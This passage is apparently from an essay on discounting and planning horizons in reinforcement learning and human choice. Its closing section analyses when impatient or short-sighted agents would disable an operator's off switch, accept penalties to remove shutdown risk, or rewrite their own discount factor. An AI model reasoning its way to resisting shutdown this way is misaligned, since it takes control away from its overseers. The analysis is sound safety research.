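S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount. The first term bounds the loss from underweighting later rewards, which can occur even with a perfect model. It is zero when the two discounts are equal. The second term bounds the loss from errors in the model, and it shrinks as the data grow. The square root in this term is the sampling error. The factor in front grows quickly with γ because a wrong prediction of the next state can make the planner misjudge the whole discounted future, and the planner can repeat the mistake at every step of the plan.

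For an evaluation discount of 0.99, the formula gives these figures in multiples of the largest reward:

| Planning discount | First term | Multiplier on the sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 20,000 |

Lowering the planning discount from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90 and cuts the multiplier on the second term from 20,000 to 200. Since the two terms move in opposite directions, an intermediate discount can give the lowest total. More data favour a higher discount.

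The bound is too loose to help a designer choose a planning discount. At γₑ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100 times the largest reward, so a loss of 90 times that reward is close to the worst possible. With 10 states, 2 actions, ten observations of each state-action pair, 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies counted, the second term is about 165 times the largest reward at a planning discount of 0.9 and about 16,500 times at 0.99. Both figures exceed the largest possible loss, so the bound doesn't rule out any loss at either discount.

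### A thousand random problems

Jiang and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five possible states and gave an average reward between 0 and 1. For each problem they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories of 10 steps, with randomly chosen actions. The planner estimated a model from each data set and found the best policy for that model at each of eleven planning discounts from 0 to 0.99. The evaluation discount was always 0.99.

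In a typical problem, the loss was a U-shaped function of the planning discount. With a low discount, the planner ignored consequences it could have predicted, and with a high one, it acted on wrong predictions. The average best discount rose with the amount of data, but it remained between roughly 0.4 and 0.65 even with 50 trajectories. A related experiment showed the overfitting directly. As the planning discount rose, the chosen policy kept doing better in the estimated model, but its real performance improved and then got worse.

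Random problems like these suit a short horizon. Because each action can send the agent to any of half the states, the effects of a choice fade quickly and a planner gains little by looking far ahead. At the fork with rewards of +1 and +2, a planner with a discount below 0.84 chooses the worse loop however much data it has. The experiment is good evidence that limited data can favour a lower discount, but a discount like 0.5 wouldn't suit a task whose main reward comes late.

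*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment on the same kind of problem and also found a U-shaped curve. It then calculated that, for these problems, the bound favours a planning discount of 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples of each action in each state, and the full 0.99 with more than 900,000. The bound is U-shaped only between those figures. In the experiments, the U appeared with just five trajectories, a total of 50 steps across 20 state-action pairs, or an average of 2.5 observations per pair. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but overstates the amount of data at which the U appears by a factor of many thousands.

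Jiang and colleagues hadn't established whether the number of candidate policies grows gradually with γ or jumps. Arumugam and colleagues sampled random worlds and found gradual growth, from 1 policy at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. That is far below 256, presumably because random worlds seldom contain the permanent traps the proof relies on.

They also got the same benefit without changing the discount. In one method, the planner assumed that it would act at random some fraction of the time, which made it harder to tailor a policy to the details of a faulty model. The loss was again U-shaped when plotted against that fraction, almost a mirror image of the first curve, and the best fraction fell as the amount of data grew. If assuming some random actions gives the same benefit as lowering γ, the benefit in these problems has little to do with a preference for early rewards.

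### Who lengthens the horizon

With its planning discount fixed at 0.5, the planner won't look further ahead even once it has a perfect model. It will make the same choices as an impatient agent with γ = 0.5 and the same model. Better data remove the reason for the low setting, but someone or something still has to raise it.

Jiang and colleagues automated that step with cross-validation. The program divides its data into three parts, plans at each candidate discount using two of them, and scores the policy in a model built from the third, always with the evaluation discount. Across 10,000 random problems, this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount at every amount of data. No fixed discount did well throughout. A planner combined with such a procedure becomes more far-sighted as its data accumulate, although nobody has changed its goal. (The method has a flaw, in that a small validation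 set can make a myopic policy look better than it is.)

They found the same pattern when computing power was the limit. They gave UCT, a search method that samples possible futures from the present state, an accurate simulator of a benchmark problem whose episodes last hundreds of steps. With a limited number of samples, searching to a moderate depth earned more reward than searching deeper, because samples of long futures covered the possibilities too thinly. As they raised the number of samples from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000, the best depth increased. So if a designer limits an agent's foresight only because deeper search doesn't improve results, the designer is likely to remove the limit when computers get faster.

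### A lower discount as a penalty on large estimates

Many agents have no model of the world and learn values directly by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that lowering γ in this method is the same as keeping the evaluation discount and adding a penalty proportional to the square of each estimated value.

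If the evaluation discount is 0.99 and the designer uses 0.9, the same estimates can be produced by a learner that keeps γ = 0.99 but has a penalty of 0.05 times the squared estimate. With its rewards multiplied by 1.1 and its learning rate divided by 1.1, this learner matches the one with γ = 0.9 exactly at every step. Statisticians call such a penalty a regulariser and use it to stop a fitted model from relying too much on a few data points.

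Lowering γ and penalising large values produce the same estimates, so a low γ isn't evidence that anyone wanted an impatient agent. But the proof also means that the penalty, like the lower γ, makes the learner undervalue distant rewards. If the penalty is fixed, more data won't correct this.

The penalty applies each time the learner visits a state, so it has little effect on rarely visited states, where the estimates are least reliable. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a low discount to help most when the data cover all states evenly. Experiments in small grid worlds with an evaluation discount of 0.99 confirmed this. A low discount also helped more when data were scarce, and when the agent moved so slowly between parts of the grid that a short run did not sample the whole grid representatively. In these experiments, a standard penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked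 about as well as a low discount.

They also trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored the results by undiscounted reward. At 200,000 steps, discount factors around 0.99 did best. With less experience, lower discount factors were generally better, though the results varied a good deal between tasks.

### When the agent can't see everything

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends the argument to agents that see only part of the state. It divides the planning loss into a part caused by the short horizon and a part caused by the estimated model, and relates both to how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. If actions don't affect which states follow, a perfectly informed agent loses nothing by planning with γ = 0. For example, an online shop whose recommendations today don't affect its customers tomorrow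 can choose the best recommendation for today.

The next experiment used 10,000 random problems with 10 states, merged into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. Blackwell's threshold, the discount factor above which the best policy stops changing, tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all the states looked the same, the threshold was 0, so a myopic agent did as well as any other.

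Lefebvre and Durand see this as support for short horizons in practical applications, where agents rarely observe everything. But the agents in this experiment respond only to their latest observation, and the merged model treats all the hidden states behind an observation as equally likely. Both restrictions matter in the bus example, where replacing an engine again costs 0.5. A manager who can't read the mileage has only one state in the merged model. Keeping the engine appears to pay 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2, so the manager always keeps it and ends up with 0.2 per period. A manager who can count periods could plan ahead even without seeing the mileage. Keeping each engine for three periods and replacing it in the fourth would yield an average of 0.375.

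They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount factor did best. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every discount factor. The experiment covered one simple task with ten training runs per setting, so it shows that the effect can occur outside random problems but not how common it is.

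### Discounting to reduce noise

Discounting also reduces noise in the feedback that policy-gradient methods learn from. These methods adjust a policy directly, making an action more likely if the rewards after it were higher than usual. But a reward that comes 1,000 steps after an action also depends on the 999 actions in between, so it is weak evidence about the first one. If every step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the undiscounted sum over 20,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 141. Discounting with γ = 0.998 reduces it to about 16.

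*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses γ as a parameter for reducing variance, although its stated goal is to maximize total undiscounted reward. Discounting nearly removes an action's estimated effects far beyond the effective horizon. If the action's real effects have faded by then, discounting reduces noise and adds little bias. If they haven't, it biases the learner against actions whose rewards come late.

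Schulman and colleagues' method has a second parameter, λ (lambda), which controls how much the learner relies on observed rewards rather than on its estimates of value. They point out that a λ below 1 causes bias only if the value estimates are inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 causes bias even when they are perfect. They also warn that bias can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

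### Raising the discount on the same game

OpenAI raised γ while training OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2, and kept the goal the same. In the game, two teams of five fight for control of a map, and a match lasts about 45 minutes. The system acts 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per match. OpenAI (2018) reported that it had gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. OpenAI listed the longest half-lives in three earlier papers on other tasks as 0.5, 4.4 and 46 seconds.

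OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the longer training run that produced the system which later beat the world champions. It gives the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), in seconds of game time. Some of the figures below follow from that formula.

| Stage of training | γ | Half-life | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run reported in June 2018, start | 0.998 | 46 seconds | 67 seconds |
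| Run reported in June 2018, end | 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Champion-beating run, start | about 0.9978 | 42 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Champion-beating run, end | about 0.9998 | 9.7 minutes | 14 minutes |

OpenAI tested how the horizon affects play by continuing to train a skilled agent, which had a horizon of 180 seconds, at several horizons. It then measured how often each version beat the original. Win rates rose with the horizon, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains got smaller. One version kept the 180-second horizon as a baseline, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

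OpenAI concluded that raising OpenAI Five's horizon from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important. It had later trained a second system from scratch, raising the horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds, and that system won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The two training runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

OpenAI Five is the clearest practical case of γ as a planning horizon. Its designers wanted to win throughout, but they raised γ once the agent was skilled enough to learn from later consequences. They tested the effect of γ on a trained agent because they expected only skilled agents to plan long-term. They changed the γ in Schulman and colleagues' method, which OpenAI Five used to estimate the effects of its actions.

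Even so, training at γ = 0.998 gave almost no weight to the end of the game. A reward 45 minutes away counted for a few billionths of a billionth of its value, compared with about 0.2% at 0.9997 and about 4% at the final setting. The agents could still learn to play for a win because they also received earlier rewards for things like wealth and kills. Early versions preferred large fights to building up resources for later, but we can't attribute this apparent impatience to the low discount factor, because those versions also had less training and OpenAI changed other settings during training.

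### Agents that learn how far to look

OpenAI's engineers changed γ by hand, whereas Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent adjust it. Their agent learns ten sets of values side by side, with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity. A small network weights each set according to the current state. The network learns to make the combined values predict the undiscounted reward more accurately, so the ten discounts are only a means to an undiscounted goal.

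A middling γ can lead to a worse choice than either a low or a high one. In one example, an agent at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 10, or go right for rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. An agent with γ below about 0.28 goes left because the 50 comes too late. An agent with γ above about 0.72 also goes left, because it gives the loss nearly as much weight as the gain. Only agents with γ between those values go right, and they end up with a total reward of 0 instead of 10.

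The tests used three small grid tasks in succession. With a single fixed discount, the best horizon was 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered items and 128 steps for a task with a large prize that disappears after a time. The adaptive agent did nearly as well as the best fixed discount on each task. In the last task it won the large prize in all ten runs, but it didn't reliably collect the small rewards that remained.

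The evidence that the network found the right horizon is weaker. In the last task, it settled on a discount that worked well by itself in only four runs, and in five others it favoured worse ones. Samiei and colleagues also reset the agent's exploration and learning rate by hand whenever the task changed, so the agent didn't have to detect the change itself. Even so, a designer can't rely on a low γ somewhere inside such an agent to keep it short-sighted, because the network can shift its weight to a longer horizon whenever that predicts the total reward better.

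## Patient decision-makers who look impatient

The designers of the agents in the previous section set the discount and could say what it was for. With people, we usually have only their choices to go on, and those can mislead us about how patient they are. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models a person who values rewards equally at every date but can't foresee later ones clearly, and who therefore chooses much as an impatient person would.

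### How a noisy forecast turns into a discount

Suppose a person will receive a reward worth u in t periods. The person doesn't know u but can imagine the reward and form an estimate, s, which is right on average but contains random error. The variance of that error (its average squared size) grows by v with each period of delay, so at a delay of t periods it is vt. The person also knows that rewards of this kind have an average value of μ and a variance of w.

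If the errors and the rewards both follow bell curves, the best forecast weights each source of information by the inverse of its variance. The estimate s then gets the share

(1/vt) / (1/vt + 1/w) = w/(w + vt) = 1/(1 + αt)

where α = v/w, the ratio of the noise added per period to the variance among rewards. The usual value μ gets the rest. Since the errors in s average out to zero, the average forecast is

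μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt)

When μ is zero, this is u/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic discounting formula with α in place of k. Gabaix and Laibson call the effect as-if discounting. The person isn't making a mistake, because anyone who took such noisy estimates at face value would overreact to them.

With α = 0.1, the weight falls to one half at a delay of ten periods. At that point the noise variance equals the variance among rewards, so the person trusts the estimate and past experience equally. The table gives average forecasts for three rewards, using the values from Gabaix and Laibson's illustration, α = 0.1 and a usual reward worth 1.

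| Delay in periods | Weight on the estimate | Forecast when the true value is 3 | Forecast when the true value is 0.5 | Forecast when the true value is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The large reward seems to lose value with distance, as it would under ordinary discounting. But the mediocre reward looks better the further away it is, and the harmful event looks pleasant from more than ten periods away. Time preference would produce neither effect, because it shrinks values towards zero rather than towards the usual reward. The resemblance to impatience therefore depends on μ being close to zero. Gabaix and Laibson think it often is, partly because choosing one option means giving up another, so an average option has little net value.

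They give the example of a driver who spots a pothole. Steering around it costs 2, and hitting it will cost 4. Potholes cost 1 on average, with a variance of 1, and from this distance the driver's estimate has an error variance of 9. The driver therefore gives the estimate a weight of one tenth and the average a weight of nine tenths. Drivers in this position expect on average to lose 1.3, which is less than the 2 for steering, so they drive on. This doesn't show that they don't care about damage a few seconds away.

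The noise would have to grow exponentially with delay to produce the same discounting as a constant γ. For γ = 0.9, its variance would be about 1.9 times the variance among rewards at a delay of ten periods, and about 38,000 times at a hundred. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions behind this "heroic".

They also describe a version in which the limit is mental capacity. A future event has N parts, and imagining n of them t periods ahead takes n × t mental steps. A person who can manage 100 steps can imagine every part of a ten-part event at delays of up to ten periods, but only five parts at 20 periods and one at 100. The weight equals the fraction of parts the person imagines, so it stays at 1 for ten periods and then falls as 10/t. Doubling the person's capacity would extend full foresight to 20 periods. This is a planning horizon that depends on computing power, as with the chess programs,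 except that foresight fades gradually beyond it.

### Does patience rise with better forecasts?

Suppose a researcher assumes this person discounts and fits a standard statistical model of noisy choice to the person's decisions. Gabaix and Laibson prove that, when μ is zero, the researcher will recover 1/(1 + αt) as the person's discount function. More data of the same kind won't reveal the error. To find out whether the person is impatient, the researcher has to change how well the person can foresee the rewards.

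If better information halves the noise variance, α falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the weight at ten periods rises from one half to two thirds. For someone with a true time preference of the same shape, the weight would stay at one half.

Gabaix and Laibson collect evidence that patience depends on foresight. In a study by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little when the task resembled foraging. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova found that people who had an hour to think before dividing work between now and later chose more patiently. When Liebman and Luttmer taught older Americans how delaying retirement increases their Social Security payments, the group's labour supply rose by four percentage points the following year.

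The retirement study is the most direct test because it changed what people knew about a later reward, whereas an hour's wait could also work by letting a temptation fade. Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that many financial education programmes have had little effect, though researchers disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

Better foresight doesn't always make people favour the later option. In the table, someone who learned the true value of the mediocre reward would want it less. So the test should check whether choices follow the true size of later rewards more closely, not just whether people wait more often.

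The person in Gabaix and Laibson's model knows how noisy their forecasts are and adjusts the weights accordingly, so they become more far-sighted as their information improves. The planner that Jiang and colleagues studied needs a separate procedure to do this.

### Will the agent pay to bind its later self?

Suppose α is 0.1, μ is zero, and the person can have 100 on some date or 105 one period later. When the earlier date is 20 periods away, the average forecasts are 33.3 and 33.9, so a small majority of people in this position would choose the 105. When the earlier date arrives, they see that the first reward is worth 100, but their average forecast for the second is 105/1.1, or about 95.5, so most of them now take the 100.

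This person wouldn't pay to prevent a preference reversal like this, because they expect to know more when the date comes, although economists often treat such reversals as a sign of weak will. An observer who knows both values can see that the original plan was better in this case, but the person can't tell in advance which plans will turn out that way.

An agent whose discount factor really changes has a reason to commit to its plan in advance. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, consider an agent that can receive either 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4 and knows both amounts exactly. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so the options are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to take the 110. At step 1 its factor has fallen to 0.75. The 100 is now two steps away and worth 56.3, while the 110 is three steps away and worth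 46.4, so the agent abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing new about the rewards. At step 0 it would have given up as much as 3.9 units of immediate reward to force itself to wait.

Preferences are time-consistent if the passage of time alone never reverses them. A constant γ makes them consistent, because moving one step closer to two rewards multiplies both values by 1/γ and leaves their order unchanged. An agent with a constant factor of 0.95 would always choose the 110, and one with 0.75 would always choose the 100. As Gan and colleagues recount, Strotz showed in 1955 that no other way of discounting guarantees consistency. A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse even though it gives each delay the same weight at every moment. Gan and colleagues' agent always discounts exponentially, but its factor changes as time passes.

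An agent like this may restrict its later self even when doing so gives up a lot of reward. In another of their examples, the discount factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 from then on. The agent can collect a reward of 4 and stay, or collect 4 and move to a place with no exit that gives 3 per step forever. If it stays, its more patient later self will go back and forth between two places for alternating rewards of 0 and 10. The first self gives those later rewards almost no weight, so it moves to the place with no exit. By the later self's standards, the result is worth 15, compared with about 22 for going back and forth.

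An agent may not realise that its preferences are inconsistent. Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate this with a gym example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

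Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to behave. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it doesn't buy the membership. Only the sophisticated agent would pay for a contract that forced it to exercise, up to a price of 1. With a constant γ, all three would behave identically.

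A patient forecaster with α = 1 and μ = 0 would on average behave like the naïve agent. At full value the plan is worth 13, so clear information about the drawbacks and benefits would persuade the forecaster to exercise. The naïve agent already has that information and still goes home. Refusing to pay for commitment therefore doesn't prove that someone is patient, though willingness to pay is evidence against a pure forecasting problem. Experiments have mostly found only weak demand for commitment, which fits either explanation.

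Gabaix and Laibson suggest observing how agents change with experience. A naïve agent should eventually notice that it breaks its plans and start to want commitment, while a forecaster should become more patient. The table also includes outside risk, such as the chance that a promised reward never comes.

| Why later rewards count for less | Effect of better forecasts | Willing to pay for commitment? |
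|---|---|---|
| Constant discount factor | None | No |
| Inconsistent discounting that the agent knows about | None | Yes |
| Inconsistent discounting that the agent doesn't know about | None | Not until it notices |
| Noisy forecasts | Choices follow true values more closely | No |
| Outside risk | Depends on whether the risk proves larger or smaller than expected | No |

### When experience doesn't help

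An experiment in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026) complicates the use of experience as a test. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of colours or patterns that earned points. They saw part of the points for each choice immediately and the rest after their next choice. Both parts counted equally towards a payment at the end of the study, so participants had no reason to give the early part more weight.

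For instance, one option might show about 4 points at once and 8 later, and another 7 at once and 3 later. The first is better, but someone who weights immediate points 2.4 times as heavily as later ones will prefer the second. The average weighting was 2.4 in the study with colours and 1.4 in the study with patterns. The two studies had 226 participants in total. The main analysis covered 87 people in one study and 90 in the other, after exclusions that were mostly for poor performance even on easier comparisons.

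People chose correctly 88% of the time in the colour study and 77% in the pattern study when the better option also showed more points immediately, but only 53% and 62% of the time when the worse option did. The bias also appeared in another 57 people who learned by watching someone else's first 63 choices, so it doesn't depend on making the choices oneself.

Time preference for money can't explain this, since all the money came at the end. People might have enjoyed seeing good numbers a few seconds sooner, but Cotet and colleagues find this explanation implausible because they calculate that the pleasure would have had to be worth at least €1.09 to participants in the colour study.

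They think people learn more slowly from delayed feedback. In one study that tested memory, people misjudged the delayed points by 2.7 on average and the immediate points by 2.0. But the evidence is mixed. Across four studies with 263 people, a model with no bias best fitted a third of them. For many of the others, the best model was one in which people learn the immediate and delayed parts equally fast but give the delayed part less weight when choosing.

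The bias grew as the experiment went on. If we had used experience to separate impatience from poor foresight, we would have wrongly concluded that these people were impatient. Experience reduces as-if discounting only if it improves forecasts of later rewards, so researchers need to measure the forecasts as well as the choices. Cotet and colleagues also suggest that slow learning from delayed feedback may explain some everyday impatience, but their evidence is weak. People with a stronger bias gave more impatient answers about money in only one of three comparisons in the colour study, and in none when the team repeated the test in another study.

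### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an agent's behaviour. It requires a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions, including how it discounts. Most work assumes a constant γ. Skalse and Abate analyse agents with any discount weights, including those of a strict lookahead, so their results apply to both impatient and short-sighted agents in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps.

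If an agent usually picks the better action but makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, even unlimited data on its choices let us infer only the differences in value between its options, not how an option's value divides between now and later.

Suppose a student can take a job worth 10 now or enrol in a course, and gives next year's rewards half weight. The course might be worth nothing now and 18 next year, or 9 now and nothing next year. The student values the course at 9 either way, and so will choose the job equally often in both cases. But we may want to know what the student would choose with a discount factor of 0.9. If the course's reward comes next year, the course is then worth 16.2 and the student should take it. If the reward comes now, the course is still worth 9 and the job is better.

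Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is nearly universal. If two ways of discounting give different relative weights to a one-step delay, then for any true rewards there is another set of rewards that leads to the same behaviour as the true ones under one way of discounting but different behaviour under the other. This holds in any task where, at some point, the agent's actions affect which state comes next. So a program meant to help short-sighted people choose as they would with better foresight can't infer those choices from their behaviour in a single setting, even with an exact model of how they discount.

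Seeing the same person in several settings can help. If the student also had to choose next year between the course's later reward and something else, we could tell the two explanations apart.

The program may also assume the wrong discount factor. Suppose it correctly assumes that the course is worth nothing now, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the student's is 0.5. To explain why the course seems to be worth 9, it infers a reward of 10 next year instead of 18. It thus treats the student's impatience as a lack of interest in what the course leads to. It would then recommend the job even to a student whose factor was 0.9, although that student should take the course.

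Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that, for nearly all the standard models of behaviour, a wrong γ can lead to inferred rewards whose best policy is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even a small error in γ doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred rewards. The student's choices would also fit a course that costs 491 now and brings 1,000 next year, because with next year's 1,000 at half weight, the total is again 9. At a factor of 0.51 the total is 19, and the student should take the course. Rewards this extreme are often implausible, and an algorithm could exclude them by limiting the size of rewards. The 2024 theorem doesn't show that errors this large are typical.

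A program that weighted rewards by 1/(1 + αt) could predict the average choices of Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster. But if it treated those weights as part of the forecaster's goal, it would keep recommending early rewards after better information had led the forecaster to prefer later ones.

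## Whether an impatient agent and a short-sighted one would avoid being switched off

An agent that earns rewards only while it runs loses future rewards when its operators switch it off. An impatient agent may not think the loss worth preventing, and a short-sighted one may not foresee it. In either case the agent lets the operators switch it off, but an upgrade affects the two agents differently, as the following invented example shows.

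An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. Its operators will switch it off after 20 steps, and it earns nothing from then on. It can permanently disable the switch, but only at the first step, and it gives up that step's reward if it does.

For an agent with discount factor γ, the 20 rewards are worth (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ). An endless run that starts one step late is worth γ/(1 − γ). The endless run is worth more when

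γ²⁰ > 1 − γ

which means when γ is above about 0.894. An undiscounted agent with a fixed lookahead just counts the rewards it can see. If it disables the switch, it sees one reward fewer than the steps in its lookahead. If it doesn't, it never sees more than 20. Disabling the switch therefore looks better only once the lookahead reaches 22 steps.

| Agent | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | Choice |
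|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.85 | 6.41 | 5.67 | Leaves it alone |
| γ = 0.9 | 8.78 | 9.00 | Disables it |
| γ = 0.99 | 18.2 | 99 | Disables it |
| No discount, 10-step lookahead | 10 | 9 | Leaves it alone |
| No discount, 21-step lookahead | 20 | 20 | Indifferent |
| No discount, 22-step lookahead | 20 | 21 | Disables it |

The agent with γ = 0.9 disables the switch although its effective horizon is only 10 steps. Each reward from step 20 onwards is heavily discounted, but together they are worth about 1.22, more than the one reward it gives up. At γ = 0.85 they are worth only 0.26.

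### What an upgrade changes

The impatient agent, with γ = 0.85, and the short-sighted agent, with a ten-step lookahead, both leave the switch alone. If the operators then give both agents a perfect model of the world and a much faster computer, the impatient agent still leaves the switch alone, because it had already taken the infinite future into account. The short-sighted agent can now search 22 steps ahead, and it disables the switch.

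The short-sighted agent may not even need the deeper search. It could learn to score the situation it would reach at the end of its ten-step search, much as Shannon's chess programs scored positions. At that point, it would have ten rewards left if the switch still worked and an unlimited number if the switch were disabled. Any score that reflects this difference would make up for the reward lost by disabling the switch.

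Better models and more computing power can remove an agent's short-sightedness but not its impatience, so a designer who wants an agent to stay indifferent to the distant future can't rely on its poor foresight.

Impatience is a weaker safeguard than this suggests, though, because it only limits how much reward an agent will give up to disable the switch. At γ = 0.85 the agent would give up as much as 0.26 of a reward, and at γ = 0.99 it would give up about 82 rewards. If an upgrade helps the more impatient agent find a way to disable the switch by sacrificing only a fifth of a reward, the agent will disable it, even though its γ hasn't changed.

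The example also makes the impatient agent look safer by giving it only one chance, early on, to disable the switch. If it could do so at any step, it would do best to wait until its last rewarded step. It would then give up one reward for an endless run of rewards starting one step later, which is worthwhile for any γ above 0.5. The agent with γ = 0.85 would therefore eventually disable the switch.

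Operators may also switch an agent off at an unpredictable time. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that faces a fixed chance of shutdown at every step and can remove the risk forever by taking a one-time penalty. With a 1% chance per step and γ = 0.99, accepting the risk is worth about 50 rewards and removing it is worth 99 minus the penalty, so the agent would accept a penalty of up to about 49. By the same formula, an agent with γ = 0.9 would leave the risk in place even if it lost only the reward it misses during the attempt. The model assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which makes resistance look more attractive than it often would be.

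An agent that discounts only because it might not survive is the least reassuring kind. If it has no time preference and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, it behaves like an agent with γ = 0.99 in every choice that doesn't affect the risk. But it would give up any finite amount of reward to remove the risk, because its expected total would rise from 100 steps' worth of reward to infinity.

### Would an impatient agent make itself patient?

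Impatience will last only if the agent has no reason to get rid of it. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.85 could rewrite itself before the first step to use γ = 0.99. The new version would disable the switch. Discounted at 0.85, that result is worth 5.67 to the present agent, compared with 6.41 for staying impatient. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.74 in discounted reward to avoid becoming patient.

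This holds for any constant γ, because the agent's later self will carry out the plan the present agent prefers. A successor with a different γ can't do better by the present agent's standards and may do worse. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) report that Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2016 for an agent that always picks the best action, foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal. Tětek and colleagues add that if a perfect optimiser's γ is lower than its designers would like, the ability to rewrite itself doesn't make it lose any more value.

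Under these assumptions, therefore, an impatient agent has no reason to become patient. One assumption is that the environment doesn't directly reward the change. If someone offered the agent an immediate reward of 0.75 to become patient, it would accept.

An impatient agent also has little reason to make sure it stays impatient. If rewards never exceed 1, everything after step 50 is worth less than 0.002 in total to an agent with γ = 0.85, so it would let its designers raise its γ at step 50 in exchange for a very small immediate reward.

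Small mistakes can have the same effect. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices, judged from the start, fall short of the best by at most a small amount ε. Because later losses are discounted, this allows a loss of up to ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent's behaviour could become as bad as possible within about 67 steps. With γ = 0.99, that would take more than 900. These are worst cases, and the agent wouldn't necessarily become more patient. But if the designers discounted only because the far future was too hard to compute, as Tětek and colleagues think likely, they will care about this loss even though it barely affects the agent's discounted return.

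Inconsistent discounting gives an agent a reason to change itself. If the hyperbolic discounter in the gym example foresaw that it would go home, it could make its later self more patient instead of paying for a contract.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offers some evidence that language models discount this way. Models chose between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's answers, and the fit improved with larger models. But these were hypothetical choices about money, which people have written a lot about, so they are weak evidence of how a model would weigh the effects of its own actions.

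### Could a short-sighted agent see the benefit of looking further?

Suppose the agent that looks ten steps ahead could extend its lookahead to 22 steps before making its first choice. It predicts that the extended version would disable the switch and earn 9 over the next ten steps instead of 10. The benefit comes after step 20, which its calculation leaves out, so by that calculation it should refuse the extension, just as the impatient agent refuses to become patient.

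The two agents' refusals are alike, but the short-sighted agent's is easier to overcome. It would count later rewards at full value if its lookahead reached them, so it doesn't need to foresee a particular benefit to start looking further ahead. A record showing that deeper searches earned more in the past would be enough, provided that something scores those searches over a longer period than the lookahead. The network that Samiei and colleagues trained already lengthens its horizon in a similar way.

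An agent that really cares only about the next ten steps is different. The limit is part of its goal, so no record of later rewards would persuade it to look further. But the ten-step window moves forward as time passes. Suppose the operators will switch the agent off after ten rewarded steps, and its only chance to disable the switch comes at step 5. At step 0 it plans to leave the switch alone, because disabling it would use up one rewarded step and bring 9 rewards instead of 10. At step 5 its window extends to step 14, where leaving the switch alone brings 5 rewards and disabling it brings 9, so it disables the switch. If the operators had asked at step 0 what it would do, it could have given an honest answer that turned out to be wrong.

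### Do most goals favour staying on?

The agent in these examples earns a reward for every step it runs, so it benefits from staying on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask whether the same is true for most goals an agent could have. They keep the world fixed and vary the reward function, which assigns a reward to each state.
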